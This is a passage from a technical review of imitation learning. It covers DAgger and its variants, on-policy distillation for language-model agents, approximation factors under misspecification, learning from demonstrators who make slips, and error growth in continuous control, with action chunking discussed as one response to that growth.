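Fifteen laps of the kart track produce about 15,000 steering labels, or 50 minutes of driving at the game's five decisions per second. The general guarantee for finite data requires far more, on the order of H² runs even when μ = 1, or about a million runs for H = 1,000, ignoring constants. Labeling takes only computing time when a planning program or language model does it, but people find it tedious and their labels are often inaccurate.

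A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. Someone labeling another driver's run gets no such response, so they can't easily judge how far to turn. Switching control between the person and the learner at each step doesn't solve this. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) reports that constant switching makes the system oscillate and that people struggle to give good corrections. Robot arms are even harder to label. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) notes that each label for an arm is a list of joint commands, which people specify poorly through a remote-control interface and can't provide as fast as the controller runs. If people label differently from how they act, a learner trained with DAgger will be faithful to their labels rather than their driving.

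Later variants divide the work differently:

| Method | Who acts during data collection | What the demonstrator does |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger, basic form | The imitator | Labels every situation without being in control |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | The imitator, until the demonstrator takes over | Watches, intervenes before trouble and hands control back |
| EnsembleDAgger | The imitator, unless an automatic test fails | Takes over when the test fails |
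| DART | The demonstrator, with random noise added to its actions | Performs the task while correcting for the noise |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | The same as in HG-DAgger | The same as in HG-DAgger, while software generates extra recoveries |

HG-DAgger restores the demonstrator's feel for the controls, which improves the corrections. But the demonstrator may drive for a long stretch and move far from the situations the imitator would reach. Small errors that never look dangerous also go uncorrected.

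EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the imitator from different starting weights. The imitator keeps control only while the copies' actions vary little and their average stays close to the demonstrator's action. Checking this distance requires the demonstrator's action at every step, which is practical when the demonstrator is a program but not when it is a person. An older method, SafeDAgger, instead trains a second model to predict whether the distance would be too large. Measuring disagreement between the copies doesn't require the demonstrator, but it misses any mistake that all the copies share.

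In DART, the demonstrator stays in control throughout. Random disturbances push the system off course, and the recordings show how the demonstrator corrects for them. Pomerleau did something similar in software by shifting camera images. DART matches the noise to the pattern of the imitator's own errors, so the recordings cover the kinds of mistakes it is likely to make. However, someone has to choose the overall size of the noise, and the demonstrator has to control a machine that is repeatedly pushed off course.

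Wang and Kantor estimate the noise from the imitator instead. They use a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. They add some noise to a recorded action and let the policy remove it, which blends what the demonstrator did with what the imitator would do. They run these blends in a simulator at 13 strengths and estimate from a fitted curve how far the unguided imitator would stray. They then place the robot at random points within that distance of the recorded corrections and compute a smooth path back from each.

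The test used a simulated three-link arm in a cluttered plane, with a path planner as the demonstrator. Cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Five rounds of HG-DAgger raised this to 87.3%, and adding the extra recoveries raised it to 89.3%. The method beat HG-DAgger by an average of 2.8 percentage points over the five rounds. It did about as well as the best fixed noise level, which had to be smaller in later rounds as the imitator improved.

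In a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, two rounds of HG-DAgger barely changed the success rate (58.1%, compared with 58.0% for cloning). Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time to intervene. The calibrated method succeeded 68.8% of the time after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. A formula generated the extra recoveries, so they show a reasonable way back to the path, but not necessarily the way the demonstrator would take.

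### Software agents that start the task themselves

Language agents are well suited to DAgger because the demonstrator is usually a larger model that can label any situation on request. (In this literature the imitator is the "student" and the demonstrator the "teacher" or "expert".) An agent that fixes software bugs reads files, runs commands and edits code over as many as 80 turns, and its input includes all earlier turns, so a wrong guess about where the bug is can affect everything that follows.

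Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, let the imitator start each task and switched to the demonstrator at a random turn between 0 and 30. The demonstrator saw the earlier turns in its own format, without being told that another model had written them, and finished the task. They kept only the runs that passed the project's tests and trained the imitator only on the demonstrator's turns.

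For the larger imitator, with 32 billion parameters, the demonstrator was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Training data added to the 32B imitator | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrator runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full demonstrator runs | 40.0% |
| The same kind of mixture, also training on the imitator's own turns | 31.8% |

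With nearly the same number of runs, corrections added 4 points, or 20 issues. Training on the imitator's own opening turns removed almost all of that gain, presumably because it reinforced the mistakes that the demonstrator then had to repair. Training on those turns made no difference for a 7-billion-parameter imitator.

The team also removed runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row, including some that had passed the tests. With these runs in the training data, the 32B model resolved only 36.4% of issues. Late switches seemed slightly more useful than early ones. Models trained on switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 resolved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, but these differences amount to only a few issues.

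This method does not inherit DAgger's no-regret guarantee, because the demonstrator determines which situations come next after the switch. The test filter also changes what the imitator learns. If the imitator's opening turns make a task impossible to complete, the run fails and the filter removes it, so the training data includes only mistakes that the demonstrator could undo. The imitator also learns only from the demonstrator's successful runs, and the demonstrator may behave differently in general.

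Selection can produce an imitator that outperforms its demonstrator. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *LLM4Cov* (2026), a small model drafts test programs for computer chips, and a larger model revises the draft that exercises the least of the chip's design. The team adds only the best revision of each draft to the training data, and only if it exercises more of the design than the draft did. The small model reached a 69.2% pass rate, 5.3 percentage points above its demonstrator.

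### On-policy distillation and DAgger

On-policy distillation also trains an imitator in situations it has reached itself. The student writes an output, and the teacher scores each token by how probable it finds that token given the text so far. Training then minimizes

the sum over tokens of KL(student ‖ teacher), averaged over the student's own outputs.

Each token the student samples gets the score log π_teacher − log π_student. If the student gave a token probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.4, the score is +0.7 and training makes the token more likely.

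In DAgger, the teacher writes what it would have done, and the student learns to reproduce it with ordinary log loss. This has two practical advantages over distillation. It works with the many commercial models that return text but not the probabilities distillation needs. It also shows the student useful actions that the student almost never produces, and that distillation would therefore rarely score. Distillation, however, penalizes the student for whatever it does that the teacher would not do.

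Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared the methods on software tasks. At each turn, a weighted coin toss decided whether the student's or the teacher's action took effect, and the teacher's share shrank during training. The teacher labeled every turn, whoever had acted. They also tried a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. The teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the training set contained 2,338 tasks. On 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues, the students resolved:

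| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with a coin toss at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the lead of 3.6 to 3.9 points over distillation isn't decisive for either student alone, but it appears in both. Distillation was especially weak early in training. A poor student acting on its own soon reaches situations it can't recover from, and the teacher then scores runs that were already going to fail.

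Li and colleagues also measured fidelity directly, as the KL divergence per token between student and teacher on text the 4B student had produced. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is a clear sign that continued training on the teacher's runs alone can make a student less faithful on its own runs. Over 1,000 tokens, 0.10 per token adds up to about 100, so even the DAgger student is very far from its teacher over a whole run.

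### The case against interaction, and a reply

The horizon-free theorem for log loss weakens the original argument for DAgger, even where mistakes are easy to undo. For a deterministic demonstrator and n labeled runs, Foster and colleagues bound DAgger's loss at order μH log|Π|/n. With μ = 1, this is the same as the bound for cloning if one rule covers all steps and each step is worth one point.

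Both bounds assume that the imitator can represent the demonstrator's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, including Foster, 2026) instead assumes that the imitator can represent the demonstrator's value function, the Q defined above, and requires only that the imitator earn as much reward as the demonstrator. Q can be much simpler than the policy. A driver may choose between two equally good routes out of a complicated habit, but Q only has to give both routes the same value.

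Recordings alone are not enough to exploit this. Suppose a driver always takes the left of two equally good routes, and the right one leads to a junction where one of two turns is a dead end. An imitator that knows only that the routes are equally good takes the right one half the time. However many recordings it has, none shows the junction, so it picks the wrong turn half the time it gets there and fails in a quarter of its runs. Cloning avoids the junction by always going left. But if there are thousands of starting points, each with its own arbitrary choice of route, cloning has to learn every choice separately. Viano and colleagues prove that any method based on recordings alone can need recordings in proportion to the number of situations, even in runs of two steps with only two candidate value functions. An imitator that can ask the demonstrator at the junction can learn which turn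 to take.

The OVI algorithm learns the policy one step at a time. It runs the part learned so far to reach step h and queries the demonstrator for its actions there. It then alternates between finding the candidate value function under which the demonstrator most outperforms the imitator and shifting the imitator toward actions to which this function assigns high value. For a fixed total reward, the number of queries grows with the horizon H as H⁵. This is polynomial, but it scales much worse with the horizon than cloning does when cloning's assumptions hold.

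In four simulated control tasks, the demonstrator was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the imitators had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Offline methods used ten demonstrator runs, and interactive methods used ten rounds of labeling. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the imitator shrank, while a simplified version of OVI still performed well with 2 units per layer. DAgger is also interactive, so interaction alone was not enough to make up for a small network. Viano and colleagues suggest that the same approach could help when a small language model learns from a large one, but they haven't tested this.

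The reply, however, concerns return, not fidelity. In another of their simulations, OVI quickly matched the demonstrator's return without reducing the total variation distance between its trajectories and the demonstrator's. DAgger took longer to reach the same return, but its trajectories did move closer to the demonstrator's.

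## Imitators that cannot match the demonstrator, and demonstrations with mistakes

The horizon-free theorem for cloning assumes that the imitator can represent the demonstrator's policy, and it guarantees that the imitator copies the demonstrator, including any mistakes. But often a small network has to copy a much larger one, or an engineer wants the demonstrator's skill without its mistakes. In either case, the guarantee can again depend on the horizon.

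### The approximation factor

If no policy in Π equals the demonstrator's, some distance remains however much data the learner has. A fair guarantee therefore compares the imitator with the best policy available. Rohatgi and colleagues use the form

Hel²(demonstrator, imitator) ≤ F × Hel²(demonstrator, best policy in Π) + a term that vanishes as n grows.

F is the approximation factor. With F = 1 and enough data, the imitator is as close to the demonstrator as any available policy.

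For log loss, F can be of order H. If the best available policy is at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the demonstrator and H = 1,000, minimizing log loss may produce a policy whose squared distance is about 0.1, ignoring constants. On a task worth one point, this raises the bound on lost reward from 0.01 to 0.32.

An invented example shows how this happens. A demonstrator writes texts of 1,000 tokens, and the prompt fully determines each text. One prompt in 20,000 asks for an unusual format. The learner has two models to choose from:

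- The narrow model copies ordinary texts exactly, but in the unusual format it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1.
- The sloppy model copies the unusual format exactly, but in ordinary texts it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99989.

The narrow model fails in one run in 20,000, and its squared distance is 0.0001. The sloppy model makes a mistake in about 10% of runs, and its squared distance is 0.107. Yet the sloppy model has the lower log loss, at 0.00011 per token, or 0.11 per text. The narrow model's log loss is 2.3 per token in the unusual format, or about 2,303 per text, which averages to 0.115 per text over all prompts. With enough recordings, selecting by log loss favors the sloppy model.

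Log loss counts the same failure many times. After one wrong token, the narrow model's run already differs from the demonstrator's, so later mistakes barely affect the Hellinger distance, but log loss still adds 2.3 for each remaining token.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that, in general, F is at most about H log W for a fixed failure probability. W is the largest ratio of the demonstrator's probability for an action to a candidate's, which is 10 in the example. If a candidate gives probability zero to an action the demonstrator takes, W is infinite, and a single recorded token can rule out an otherwise excellent model. When the demonstrator is a program whose probabilities are available, the learner can avoid this by mixing a little of the demonstrator's probability into each candidate's during training, although F still grows with H.

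### Can another method do better?

With unlimited computation, yes. A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator compares candidates in pairs. For each recorded run, it takes the ratio x of the two candidates' probabilities for the whole run and computes

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. A positive value counts against the first candidate. The method keeps the candidate with the lowest total score against its strongest rival. In the example, the narrow model scores about 1 on each unusual text, which averages only 0.00005 over all prompts. It scores −0.027 on each ordinary text, so it wins easily. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that F is then a constant, whatever the horizon, and that the data requirement is of the same order as for log loss under realizability.

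Comparing two candidates this way is simple, but a neural network can represent an enormous number of them, and the method must search for the best candidate and its strongest rival at the same time. Unlike log loss, the method's score doesn't split into a separate term for each token.

Objectives that do split into steps have a limitation that more data can't remove. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a learner that fixes its policy one step at a time and knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities up to the current step. Even this learner has F of order H on some tasks. It must make an imperfect choice at step 5 without knowing what the demonstrator does at step 50, so it can't tell which choice will fit the later steps. The result also covers some interactive methods.

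This barrier has been proved only for a construction in which the best available policy is at a squared distance of 2⁻ᴴ, which is already below one in a million at H = 20. It remains open whether every step-by-step method must do this badly at more ordinary distances, though the example shows that log loss does.

Another kind of fast algorithm might still get past the barrier, but probably not by much. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce F to a constant, or even to a power of log H, for simple models that compute next-token probabilities from a fixed list of features. The proof assumes that Learning Parity with Noise is hard, as cryptographers believe. The goal in that problem is to find a hidden set of positions in a string of bits. Each example gives a string and a label for whether those positions hold an odd number of ones, but some of the labels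 are wrong.

The result doesn't rule out a factor such as √H, and it doesn't apply to learners that see the demonstrator's probabilities. For models with only two possible tokens, the team also gives an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time and achieves a factor of order H/K. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, that is 100 instead of 1,000. However, the computing time rises steeply with K.

### A different measure of distance

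Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the factor of H comes from using Hellinger distance. They instead measure closeness by KL divergence over whole runs, with the demonstrator as the first argument, the quantity that log loss minimizes. If the ratios between the demonstrator's and the candidates' probabilities are bounded, the approximation factor is 1 + ε for any ε > 0, regardless of the run's length.

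The horizon now appears in the data term instead, which grows in proportion to H/n even when the same rule is used at every step. Xu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable, but they consider it the lesser problem because more recordings shrink the data term but not the approximation term.

In the example, KL divergence ranks the models in the same order as log loss. The sloppy model scores 0.11 and the narrow one 0.115, although the sloppy model fails about 2,000 times as often. Xu and colleagues' theorem is therefore useful to someone who cares how well the model predicts each token, including tokens in rare formats, but it doesn't remove the problem for anyone who wants to know how often an imitator's runs depart from the demonstrator's. The best available policy's own divergence also usually grows with H, so 1 + ε times that divergence can still be large over long rollouts.

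### What reverse-KL distillation guarantees

On-policy distillation uses KL divergence with the student first, often called reverse KL. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) study what this measure can guarantee when the student can't match its teacher. They assume that the student's divergence isn't concentrated in very rare runs. Formally, if K is the sum of the per-step divergences along one of the student's runs, the average of K² is at most B times the average of K. The best possible data term is then of order B/n, and any learner that achieves it has an approximation factor at least of order B.

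No H appears in this result, but B can contain it. If the divergence at each step can be as large as G, the general bound gives B = HG. The results for the three measures compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Measure over whole runs | Method | Approximation factor | Data term, one rule for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | Log loss | H | 1/n |
| KL, demonstrator first | Log loss | 1 + ε | H/n |
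| KL, imitator first | Corrected distillation | B | B/n |

The correction in the last row is necessary because ordinary distillation can get stuck with a bad student. Suppose the demonstrator almost always drives straight on at a junction. One candidate student turns into a side street nearly every time, but once there it drives as the demonstrator would. A better candidate drives straight on, but would handle the side street badly if it ever went there. If training starts with the bad candidate, nearly all runs from this junction go through the side street, where the better candidate looks worse, so training keeps the bad one.

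In Liu and colleagues' version of this trap, training starts from a candidate picked at random and returns the bad candidate at least a quarter of the time, even after on the order of B³ runs. The result covers DAgger-style training on all past runs as well as common forms of distillation. It is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the imitator with the policy that does best on the situations visited in training, because here that policy is the bad candidate.

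The algorithm gives less weight to situations that a candidate policy would rarely reach on its own, and it caps the loss from any single run. It has to keep a separate weight for every candidate, so it is a proof of what is possible but not yet a practical training method.

Interaction can even be a disadvantage when the teacher reveals only the probability of the action taken. A student that queries the teacher about its own actions may repeatedly get low probabilities without learning which action is likely. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of runs it needs by nearly the number of possible actions. The teacher's own runs already show which actions it makes likely. Liu and colleagues prove that recordings of these runs, together with the teacher's probabilities for the recorded actions, are enough for the optimal rate if no run is vastly more probable under the student than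 under the teacher.

Reverse KL, which puts the imitator first, limits behavior that is rare in the demonstrator more tightly than forward KL, which puts the demonstrator first. If the demonstrator causes an event once in a million runs, a forward KL of 0.1 allows the imitator to cause it in 9.5% of runs, while a reverse KL of 0.1 allows only about 1.2%. Even 1.2% is far too high if the event is a fatal crash. However, reverse KL is lenient toward missing behavior. If the demonstrator passes an obstacle on either side equally often and the imitator always goes left, reverse KL is only 0.69, whereas forward KL is infinite.

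### Evidence from language models

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much realizability matters in practice. They improved a base model by reinforcement learning and used it as the demonstrator for a fresh copy of the same base model, so the student could represent the demonstrator. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, cloning matched the demonstrator's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than cloning.

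Cloning fell well short when the students learned from other sources. These were reference solutions for the puzzle and, for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of them. This supports the view that cloning usually suffers from mismatch rather than from the length of the run. But the comparison isn't clean, because a demonstrator trained from the student's own starting weights is also much closer to the student to begin with, which may make it easier to copy for other reasons.

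Zhang and colleagues also prove that mismatch can hurt even when H = 1, where errors cannot compound. Suppose a demonstrator solves a problem by a short method 99% of the time and by a long method 1% of the time, and the student can only learn the long one. Only one recording in 100 is useful, so in the worst case the student needs about 100 times as many recordings. If the student instead writes its own answers and the demonstrator scores them, the student can discover that the long method is acceptable.

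This works only if the demonstrator's other preferences don't mislead the student. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with policies that aim at a point on a plane and land randomly around it. The demonstrator aims at (−2, 2), and landing anywhere in the upper half of the plane counts as a success. A student that can aim only at points on the vertical axis settles on (0, 2) and succeeds 97.7% of the time, while one that can aim only along the diagonal y = x settles on (0, 0) and succeeds half the time.

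These results concern reward, not how closely the student's behavior matches the demonstrator's. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 answers from each to competition mathematics problems. The student's accuracy was only 5.5 points lower, but answer lengths alone imply a total variation distance of at least 30%, and the share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 points. They conclude that distance is too pessimistic a guide to performance. The comparison also shows that a good score is weak evidence that a student behaves like its teacher. Using recordings alone, the ρ-estimator already finds a policy whose distance from the demonstrator is within a constant factor of the smallest available. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that interaction helps find a student that scores well, not one that is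 closer to the demonstrator.

### Demonstrators who slip

Sriraman and colleagues keep realizability and change the target. At each step, the demonstrator follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and a slip policy with probability η. The learner sees only the mixture but has to match the clean policy. If the clean policy and the candidates are deterministic and the learner knows how slips occur, the squared distance from the clean policy is at most of order

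(1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Without slips, the first factor is 1. Otherwise it multiplies the number of recordings needed:

| Chance of a slip per step | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 23,600 |
| 5% | 187 | 2 × 10²² |

Sriraman and colleagues prove that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. If a slip takes the run somewhere the clean policy would never go, only a recording without slips shows what the clean policy does near the end. With a 1% slip rate and 1,000 steps, about one recording in 23,000 has no slips.

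Querying the demonstrator in situations the imitator reaches avoids this, because the imitator's action determines what comes next, so a slip spoils only one answer. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, needs a number of rounds that grows with H². In a variant for deterministic clean policies, the number of rounds doesn't depend on H. The variant also requires no knowledge of how slips occur, provided they are not too frequent and no single wrong action is too common among them. If a fifth of answers are random choices among seven actions, the variant's bound is about 1.7 times its value without slips, at any horizon.

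The team tested the idea on a small transformer that adds 31 numbers, keeps only the remainder after division by 7, and writes out every running total. In the noisy version, the demonstrator writes a random digit with probability 0.2 at each step, and after its first wrong digit everything it writes is random. Only about one recording in 340 is correct throughout. After more than a million interactions, cloning and two forms of on-policy distillation had learned nothing, while two forms of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Without this noise, most methods worked, and cloning learned fastest.

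The tested forms of NAIL differ from distillation mainly in that the student always writes its most probable token during training, instead of sampling each token from its own probabilities. A student that has learned to match an error-prone demonstrator will also make errors if it samples, and in this task the demonstrator's answers are useless after the first wrong digit. Sriraman and colleagues chose this kind of noise as a worst case, and the other methods might have some success with milder noise.

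They also trained a 270-million-parameter model on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter demonstrator. To create noise, they raised the demonstrator's sampling temperature, which flattens its probabilities. A token 1,000 times as probable as another at temperature 1 is only 5.6 times as probable at temperature 4. The demonstrator's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.89% to 0%. Only the reverse-KL form of NAIL remained effective, while cloning and both forms of on-policy distillation stayed at zero. One possible reason is that a higher temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, so the demonstrator's probabilities remain informative even when nearly all its samples are nonsense.

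### Human text and typing errors

A language model trained on human text is surely misspecified, since no network reproduces the distribution of human writing exactly. But the approximation factor is of little use here. A factor of H gives a useful bound only if the best available model is within a squared distance of about 1/H from the distribution of human writing, measured over whole texts. For 1,000 tokens that is 0.001, and it is unlikely that any model is that close. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their notion of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining. It fits a student that can almost copy another model.

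The theory of slips applies only if the goal is to copy an author who makes fewer slips than the one who wrote the text. Sriraman and colleagues count typos in human text as slips. But most typos don't disrupt the text that follows, so the exponential worst case better describes a wrong step in a long calculation than a typo. Interaction is also rarely possible in pretraining, because the writers aren't there to show how they would continue the model's text.

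The data alone can't show whether an error is noise. If someone writes "alright" one time in 100 and "all right" the rest, "alright" may be a slip or a choice, and the recordings would be the same either way. This is why Sriraman and colleagues need extra assumptions when they don't know the slip policy. Whoever trains the imitator has to decide what it should copy.

If the goal is to predict what a particular person will write, their typing errors are part of the behavior to copy, like the overshoots of a driver who misjudges one turn in ten. Copying the errors is also easier, because the horizon-free theorem applies directly to the person who makes them. If the imitator drafts letters for that person to sign, the better target is what they would send after proofreading, which they can show by correcting drafts.

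Always choosing the most probable token worked well against slips, but it also removes deliberate variety. If a person begins 60% of letters with "Hi" and 40% with "Hello", the imitator would always write "Hi".

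## Stability and imitation in continuous control

A language model picks each token from a finite list, so it can match its demonstrator's choice exactly. A steering angle can be any real number in a range, and a learned angle is almost never exactly right. If any difference from the demonstrator's action counts as a mistake, the error rate e is 1, and the bound eH² exceeds the total reward available. The horizon-free theorem also gives no useful bound for a deterministic demonstrator, because every run contains a mistake.

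*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a learner given only n exact values of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 and the fact that the function's slope never exceeds 1. The learner can get within about 1/n of the function on average, but in the worst case its chance of being exactly right at a new point is zero, however large n is.

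Dividing the range of actions into bins and treating each bin as a token makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding introduces its own error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that this error can compound over long runs even if the model fits the rounded actions perfectly. The paper bounds the lost reward for plain cloning with log loss when the dynamics are stable and the policies are smooth. Adding a model of the dynamics removes the need for the rounded policy to be smooth and makes the rounding error depend less on the horizon. With continuous actions, the outcome depends on how large an error is and on how it then grows or shrinks under the system's dynamics.

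### What happens to a small error

Let x be the distance between the imitator's path and the demonstrator's. Suppose each step multiplies x by a factor a and adds a new error of 0.001:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + 0.001, starting from zero.

| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.1 | 138 |

With a = 0.9, the deviation settles at 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, where the 0.001 error added at each step equals the amount by which the existing deviation shrinks. With a = 1.1, the same errors produce a deviation of about 138 after 100 steps.

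The factor by which a deviation is multiplied at each step depends partly on the policy. Suppose a deviation stays constant without correction. If the demonstrator corrects a tenth of it at each step, the factor is 0.9. An imitator that steers by a tenth in the wrong direction has a factor of 1.1. Both policies choose the same action on the demonstrator's path, where the deviation is zero, so recordings that never leave that path can't be used to distinguish them.

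Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict definition of stability. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖.

The effect of a different starting state or a different action may grow at first, by up to a factor of C, but then shrinks geometrically. Dynamics are open-loop stable if this holds for actions fixed in advance. They are closed-loop stable with a given policy if it holds while the policy reacts to each state, where u and u′ now denote disturbances added to the policy's actions. A robot arm is usually open-loop stable if a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the hand toward the commanded position. A walking robot usually isn't, so it will soon fall if it replays a fixed list of joint commands.

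### Two systems with the same recordings

One might expect an imitator to be safe if the dynamics are stable both on their own and with the demonstrator in control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove otherwise. They construct a family of such tasks with smooth dynamics and smooth, deterministic demonstrators. From n recordings, a learner can bring its action error on the demonstrator's states down to some small ε. But for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, some task in the family has an expected extra cost of at least order

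min(1.05ᴴ ε, 1/(ML²)),

where L limits how steeply the policy's average action changes with the state, and M limits how sharply it curves. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at H = 100 and 17,000 at H = 200. A simple policy looks only at the current state, has a smoothly varying average action, and adds the same kind of noise everywhere, if any. The training method is irrelevant. The result covers cloning and also offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function.

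The proof rests on a pair of systems, each with a state of two numbers, y and z, and an action of two numbers, u and v. For one choice of the proof's parameter, they are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next y | 1.4y + 0.6z + u | −0.9y + 0.6z + u |
| Next z | −0.6y + 0.2z + v | 0.2z + v |
| Demonstrator's u | −1.4y − 0.6z | 0.9y − 0.6z |
| Demonstrator's v | 0.6y | 0 |

Both systems are stable with no action. In one step, each demonstrator brings y to zero and cuts z to a fifth of its value. If a recording starts with y = 0, then y stays at zero and the recording shows only u = −0.6z, v = 0 and a shrinking z. Such recordings are identical for A and B.

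The demonstrations contain no information about how to react to y. An imitator that matches them uses u = ky − 0.6z for some k, so each step multiplies y by 1.4 + k in system A and by k − 0.9 in system B. These factors always differ by 2.3, so at least one has a magnitude of 1.15 or more. A's demonstrator uses k = −1.4, which brings y to zero in one step in A but makes it grow 2.3-fold per step in B. B's demonstrator uses k = 0.9, which has the reverse effect. Even with the best compromise, k = −0.25, a deviation of 0.001 in y grows to about 1 after 50 steps in either system.

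Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but then the imitator would no longer be copying the term −0.6z. In system A, that term makes a deviation dangerous. Without it, a positive y pushes z down, and z then pulls y back. The demonstrator's action cancels this pull, so an imitator that copies it must also react correctly to y.

The first deviation arises in another region of the state space, where half of the recordings start. There the demonstrator must apply a complicated function of the state to arrive at y = 0. The imitator learns this function only approximately, so it arrives with a small nonzero y. Smoothness then makes its reaction near zero almost linear, as in the example.

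### Ways around the lower bound

An imitator that alternates between k = −1.4 and k = 0.9 avoids this exponential growth. In either system, one of the two values removes y completely, and the other multiplies y by 2.3 only once. Choosing between them by coin toss usually works too. The chance that y remains halves with every step, although y keeps growing in the few runs where it does remain. A policy with memory could compare its last action with the result and work out which system it is controlling. None of these policies is simple in the sense of the theorem. Simchowitz and colleagues show that such strategies defeat this particular construction, but the strategies are not a general remedy. For a broader class of smooth random policies, the researchers still prove exponential growth, though only up to a lower ceiling.

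In the paper's simulations of a task built this way, ordinary cloning did worse in rollouts as training went on, even while its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions beat every learned policy because the stable dynamics kept damping the effects of those actions. Diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing their actions in blocks of four or eight helped further.

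Different data also solve the problem. If the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly in every direction, plain cloning's error grows only polynomially with H, even if the dynamics are unstable without the demonstrator. In the two-system example, one recorded step with y = 0.1 is enough, because the demonstrator responds with −0.14 in A and +0.09 in B.

Knowing the dynamics lets the learner reject any policy that would be unstable. If the imitator is closed-loop stable in the true system, its extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total action error on the demonstrator's states. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this factor is 30 for any horizon.

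If the dynamics are open-loop unstable, no offline method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. The lower bound on the error rises to order min(2ᴴ ε, 1) for every policy, including randomized policies and those with memory. This result requires the number of state variables to grow with log H (43 are enough for H = 100), because alternating strategies can still work in one dimension. Avoiding the exponential growth requires different data or further interaction.

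### Executing actions in chunks

Most current robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, from one observation and carry out some or all of it before observing again. *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can help an imitator, even though control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback.

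To see the mechanism, suppose the imitator has learned system B's policy but is running in system A, with an initial deviation of y = 0.001. If it reacts to y at every step, y grows to about 17,000 in 20 steps. If it instead computes 20 actions at once from the first state, as if it were in B, only the first action contains a wrong correction. That correction would have removed the deviation in B, so the other 19 actions don't react to y. In A, y rises to about 3.1 times its initial size, and then the system's own stability reduces it to 0.38 times its initial size by the end of the chunk. With chunks shorter than 15 steps, y is still larger at the end than at the start.

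Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks keep the squared error over a whole run within a constant factor of the squared error on recordings, and that this factor does not depend on H. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the steepness of the policy and the constant C, but it is large when ρ is close to 1. The dynamics must be open-loop stable, and the robot must execute the chunk, since predicting a long chunk and replanning after its first action doesn't help. The theorem also assumes that each chunk is what some policy would do in an imagined system which that policy stabilizes.

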